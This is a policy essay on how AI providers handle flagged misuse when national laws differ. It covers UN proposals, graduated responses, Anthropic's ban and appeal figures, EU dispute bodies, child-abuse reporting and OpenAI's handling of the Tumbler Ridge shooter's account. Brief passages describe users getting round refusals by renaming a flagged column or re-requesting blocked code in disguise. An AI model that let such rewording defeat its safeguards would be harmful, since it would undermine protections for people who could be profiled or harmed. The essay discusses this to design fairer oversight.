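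The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence and is not supposed to prescribe policy. Both bodies cover only non-military uses, and neither has the job of defining misuse. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons may produce a definition, but only for those weapons.

The proposals that come closest to defining misuse of AI would add a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes drafts from China and Russia. China's draft would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Companies could also be liable for providing technical support if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using it. A provider whose monitor had flagged a user would then find it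 hard to claim it didn't know.

Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, with a general clause for other intentional acts that cause substantial harm. According to Meduza, Russia wanted offences such as extremism and subversion in the original treaty but didn't get them. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone adds new crimes. Anjum and Abdalla rightly point out that the treaty already covers fraud or hacking committed with AI, because its offences don't depend on the technology.

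States will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate such a protocol. If China's clause on false information became law, a monitor would need a way to determine which government's version of events was true.

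## What a monitor should do when the definition is disputed

When a monitor flags a disputed use, the provider should record what the user did separately from the verdict on it. A reviewer in any country can check the code to see whether the program adds a column that marks members of an ethnic minority, but whether that is misuse depends on whose rule applies. If the case file contains only the verdict, a user who wants to contest it can't tell whether to dispute the facts or the rule.

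Separate records also let a provider act while people still disagree about the rule. The more a response could hurt the user, the more widely people should accept the rule behind it. A provider needs little authority to decline a request, because businesses are mostly free to choose what they sell. It needs better grounds to close an account that somebody relies on for work, and much better grounds to report somebody to the police.

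### Responses from mild to severe

| Response | What it costs a user flagged by mistake | What the provider should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, with a notice about the rule | Almost nothing | A sign that a relevant law may forbid the act |
| Withhold one function and do the rest | Part of one task | A published rule against that function |
| Ask for evidence, such as a licence | Delay and some privacy | A rule with an exception that the evidence could prove |
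| Send the case to a human reviewer | A stranger reads the conversation | A flag that the monitor can't resolve, or a severe possible harm |
| Suspend the account | Every use of the service, including harmless ones | Confirmed facts and a clear breach of a published rule |
| Report to the authorities | A police visit, arrest or worse | A serious crime under all the relevant laws, or an imminent danger to life |

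The order is approximate, since some users would mind a stranger reading their conversations more than they would mind a refusal. A suspension can also affect more than one account. When OpenAI bans someone, it may close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

When every relevant law forbids an act, mild responses such as asking for a licence or sending a notice make little sense. Nobody can produce a licence to trade photographs of a child's abuse, and a notice would only warn the user to be more careful. The monitor should block the request at once. What happened may still be in doubt, so a person should check the facts before the provider suspends or reports anyone.

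When the laws differ, the provider's response should depend on who would be harmed. If a state forbids a political article and the only supposed victim is its reader, the provider can answer with a notice, or geoblock the answer and disclose that it has done so. If the act could injure somebody else, it is better to withhold the disputed function, because the provider can still supply the program later if a reviewer decides the user was right, but can't take it back once the police have used it.

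Evidence helps when the countries agree on the rule and only a fact is missing. For example, a letter from a hospital can support a security tester's request for help testing its systems, because nearly every country allows owners to test their own systems. No document would settle a dispute about the rule itself, such as whether ethnic profiling is acceptable.

Suspending someone over a disputed act is fair mainly when the person knows the provider's rule and keeps trying to get around it. Reporting such an act to the police is seldom justified unless someone's life is in danger.

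Explaining a refusal can help people get around it. A contractor who learns which column led to the refusal can rename the column, or take that part of the work to another provider. For biological weapons, this risk is a good reason to explain very little. For disputed acts, the explanation is usually worth the risk, since people can neither follow nor challenge a rule they don't know about.

### The police contractor's request, step by step

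Suppose the monitor summarises the contractor's whole account and detects the purpose of the program. The provider could then record each step with the rule behind it:

| Step | What the provider does | Rule applied | Who wrote the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Records that the program matches names and marks a minority, and that the connection came through B | None | Nobody |
| Withholding | Refuses to write the column that marks the minority | Ban on ethnic discrimination | The provider |
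| Evidence | Asks for the police contract and the statute before continuing with the name matching | A's law on delegating police work | A's legislature |
| Human review | Checks export controls and sanctions | C's laws | C's legislature and government |
| Suspension | Closes the account if the contractor requests the column again in disguise | Ban on evading safeguards | The provider |
| Report | Sends nothing to B's police unless C also makes the act a crime | Dual criminality | The legislatures of B and C |

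The reviewer should note that B's law may forbid the program but shouldn't rely on that law, since the connection may only have passed through B. Reporting the contractor to A's police would be pointless because the police ordered the software.

The record shows that the provider wrote the rules behind both the refusal and the suspension, so the provider can't claim that it merely enforced the law, and the contractor knows whom to argue with. He can appeal to the provider, but the passengers can't because they have no account and probably don't know that the program exists.

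### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for July to December 2025, the latest period with available figures. Anthropic published figures for the second half of 2024 in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and for the first half of 2025 that August (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Successes per 100 appeals |
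|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Neither rate shows that about 3% of Anthropic's bans are mistakes, because people choose whether to appeal. A spammer with a thousand throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may give up or switch to another company's chatbot. The published figures are consistent with 1% of the latest bans being wrong, and also with 10%. If 1% were wrong, 14,500 people lost their accounts unfairly and about one in nine got theirs back. If 10% were wrong, 145,000 people did and about one in 85 got theirs back.

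Anthropic also judges the appeals itself, under its own rules. It can ban users for breaching its policy on supported regions, so a person in an excluded country may lose an appeal without having done anything harmful. The ban would be correct under Anthropic's rule, and the appeal wouldn't test whether the rule was fair. The figures would be more useful if Anthropic broke them down by rule and country and had outsiders check a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

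### Reasons and outside appeals in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to an explanation as well as access to a company's own appeal process. When an online service restricts someone's content or account, Article 17 generally requires it to state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and which law or contract term the user broke. The last item is the most useful in a disputed case because it shows who made the rule.

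Users of online platforms can complain to the company and also take the dispute to a certified outside body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that this right extends to people whose reports of illegal content a platform rejected. Both the person who wrote a post and someone hurt by it can therefore seek a review.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, taking 65 days on average (*Transparency Report*, 2026). This is much faster than the ten months Meta's Oversight Board took over the rap video, but slow for someone who has lost an account. In 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares several bodies, including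 User Rights in Berlin, where Eder and Russo work. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the figures for platforms' internal appeals.

| Who reviewed the decision | Share overturned |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on its own bans | 3.3% |
| Platforms in the EU, on their own decisions | About 30% of 165 million |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all cases where it saw the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions where it saw the content | 35% |
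| User Rights, cases with a substantive legal review | 72.1% |

These rates don't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes than social networks. Many of the platform cases concern single posts rather than whole accounts, and people who take a dispute to an outside body probably have stronger complaints than most. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all its concluded proceedings, but that figure includes cases where the platform lost because it hadn't supplied the information. Still, outside reviewers who saw the evidence often disagreed with the company, which is a good argument for outside review.

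Outside review is weakest for account suspensions, the cases most like an AI provider's bans. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review the content in fewer than 150. An AI provider would have less excuse for withholding the evidence, since the user who appeals took part in the conversation and could agree to share it.

The outside bodies can't force a platform to obey. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok's final handling of content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's did in only about 13%. Appeals Centre Europe covers six social media services and no chatbots. It tests whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account, and doesn't hear disputes about illegal content. A similar body for AI could tell the police contractor whether the provider had applied its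 ban on discrimination correctly, but it wouldn't decide whether A's law or B's should prevail.

### The duty to report child abuse material

A provider can restore an account it suspended by mistake, but it can't undo a police raid. American law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find, an area where nearly every country agrees on what counts as misuse. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes them to police in the United States and abroad, so the provider doesn't have to choose a police force.

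The law doesn't require companies to look for the material. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) explains why this matters under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits searches by the government but not by private companies. If the government made companies search, a court might treat them as its agents. One appeals court therefore distinguished "mandated reporting" from "mandated searching" when it upheld the law. However, a company can avoid having anything to report by not looking.

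Anthropic reported 5,005 items to NCMEC in the second half of 2025, up from 613 in the first half. Its page for the first half mentions only software that matches known files, while its page for the second half also mentions classifiers, which can detect new material. Some of the increase may therefore come from better detection rather than more abuse.

Canada has its own reporting law, so an American provider may have duties in both countries. Bill C-216 would require companies to send all their notices under that law to one designated police body, according to the text published by the Parliament of Canada. In its policy, Anthropic promises reports to "relevant authorities" without specifying a country, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas.

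### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, five students and an educational assistant at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account and sent it to human review. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its usage policy but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for contacting the police. After the authorities named the shooter, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account.

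About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to act, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Standard. Giansante (2026) writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that some urged the company to alert Canadian police. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, as Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports. That allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, and no court has ruled on it. OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss the lawsuits by victims and their families, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

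Nobody has established that a report would have prevented the shooting. That depends on what the police would have done with it and whether they could have kept her away from guns for eight months. But Altman has apologised for not alerting them, and O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the same account under its current criteria, which don't require a user to have discussed a target, a weapon and a time. The minister said OpenAI would also recheck older cases, but the company didn't confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

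The reviewers disagreed about how likely the user was to act, not about the definition of misuse. Mass murder is a crime in Canada and the United States, and OpenAI's own policy forbade what she had typed. Reporting is therefore hard even when all the rules agree, and harder when national laws differ.

The case also had a more practical cross-border problem. According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government says OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting without mentioning the account, and asked them a day later for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI has since promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

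The lawsuits raise the question of whose privacy law protects the conversations. When British Columbia's attorney general announced the province's lawsuit, she said OpenAI had refused to give it the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ordered most of it released on 3 December. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge noted that nobody there had asserted a privacy interest and that the province itself opposed secrecy. The judge also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts decide that the Act doesn't apply, chatbot users will have less protection than people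 who send email.

### Whether the law should require more reports

Giansante argues that companies shouldn't set their own thresholds for reporting danger. Banks must report suspected money laundering, and health professionals have a duty to report patients who pose a serious threat. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) had warned soon after the shooting that a low threshold would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose harmless people to police investigations. The same reasoning could extend to email and stored documents. Geist wants companies to publish their standards and count their reports, and governments to write uniform rules if those standards are too strict.

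The comparison with health professionals is weaker than it looks because a psychologist has met the patient, while a chatbot's reviewer has only text, which could be a threat, a joke or a chapter of a crime novel. Someone could also pose as an enemy and type violent threats to get the police to raid that person's home, as Futurism warned about OpenAI's reporting. Real plans are rare, so most flags will be false, as in sanctions screening. But Giansante is right that legislatures should decide instead of companies, and they can do so without setting a low threshold.

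As published by the Parliament of Canada, Bill C-34 would require a new commission to issue guidelines on when online services, including large chatbots, should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That wording is looser than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". The bill wouldn't generally require services to search for such content. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to crisis services staffed by people.

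The bill would also require social networks to provide figures on their reports to the police, but forbid them to tell a user about a report when notifying the user of other measures. Secrecy can protect an investigation, but people who are wrongly reported can't appeal a report they don't know about. The minister responsible is open to amendments, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association warns that platforms could suppress lawful speech to avoid fines (Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026)).

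In the United States, de Mello Barreto had already examined how the child abuse law might extend to catastrophic AI misuse, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Another model is the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to keep records but doesn't itself let officials read them without legal process. Because conversations with a chatbot can reveal much more than bank transfers, de Mello Barreto suggests scanning only for a few predefined dangers, deleting records after a set time, and forbidding the police to use them for other offences.

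The limit on other offences would matter especially across borders, where a conversation about one danger may contain evidence of an act that only one of the countries involved punishes.

### Which country's police to tell

A provider could notify the police where the user is, where the threatened person is, or where the provider is based. The best choice is usually a force that can protect the person in danger. If a user in Spain threatens a former partner in Canada, Canadian police can warn her and Spanish police can find him, so both may need to know. If the provider is based in the United States, American police could pass the message on, but that takes time.

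Sending a user's conversation to the police becomes dangerous when the user's state persecutes people like him. Suppose a gay man lives in a country that imprisons people for gay sex, and he tells a chatbot that he plans to kill a man who is blackmailing him. The threat may be real, and the blackmailer has a right to protection. But if the provider sends the whole conversation, the police also get evidence that could put the user in prison for being gay.

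The provider could send only the threat, the names and the location. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because the police may question the person who made the threat about the motive or demand the rest of the information. OpenAI (2026) requires government requests to come with legal process consistent with international human rights norms, unless it has a good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury. A persecuting state could try to exploit this emergency exception by inventing a threat from a dissident and demanding an answer within hours.

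When the threat is vague, the provider should interrupt the conversation, offer help and keep the case under human review rather than notify a government it doesn't trust. When a killing seems imminent, it may have to notify the police despite the risk to the user. The provider should decide in advance which police forces it will contact and what information it will withhold, because a reviewer with an hour to act can't assess a country's courts. OpenAI promised Canada direct police contacts 16 days after the shooting, and less trustworthy governments can now ask for the same arrangement.
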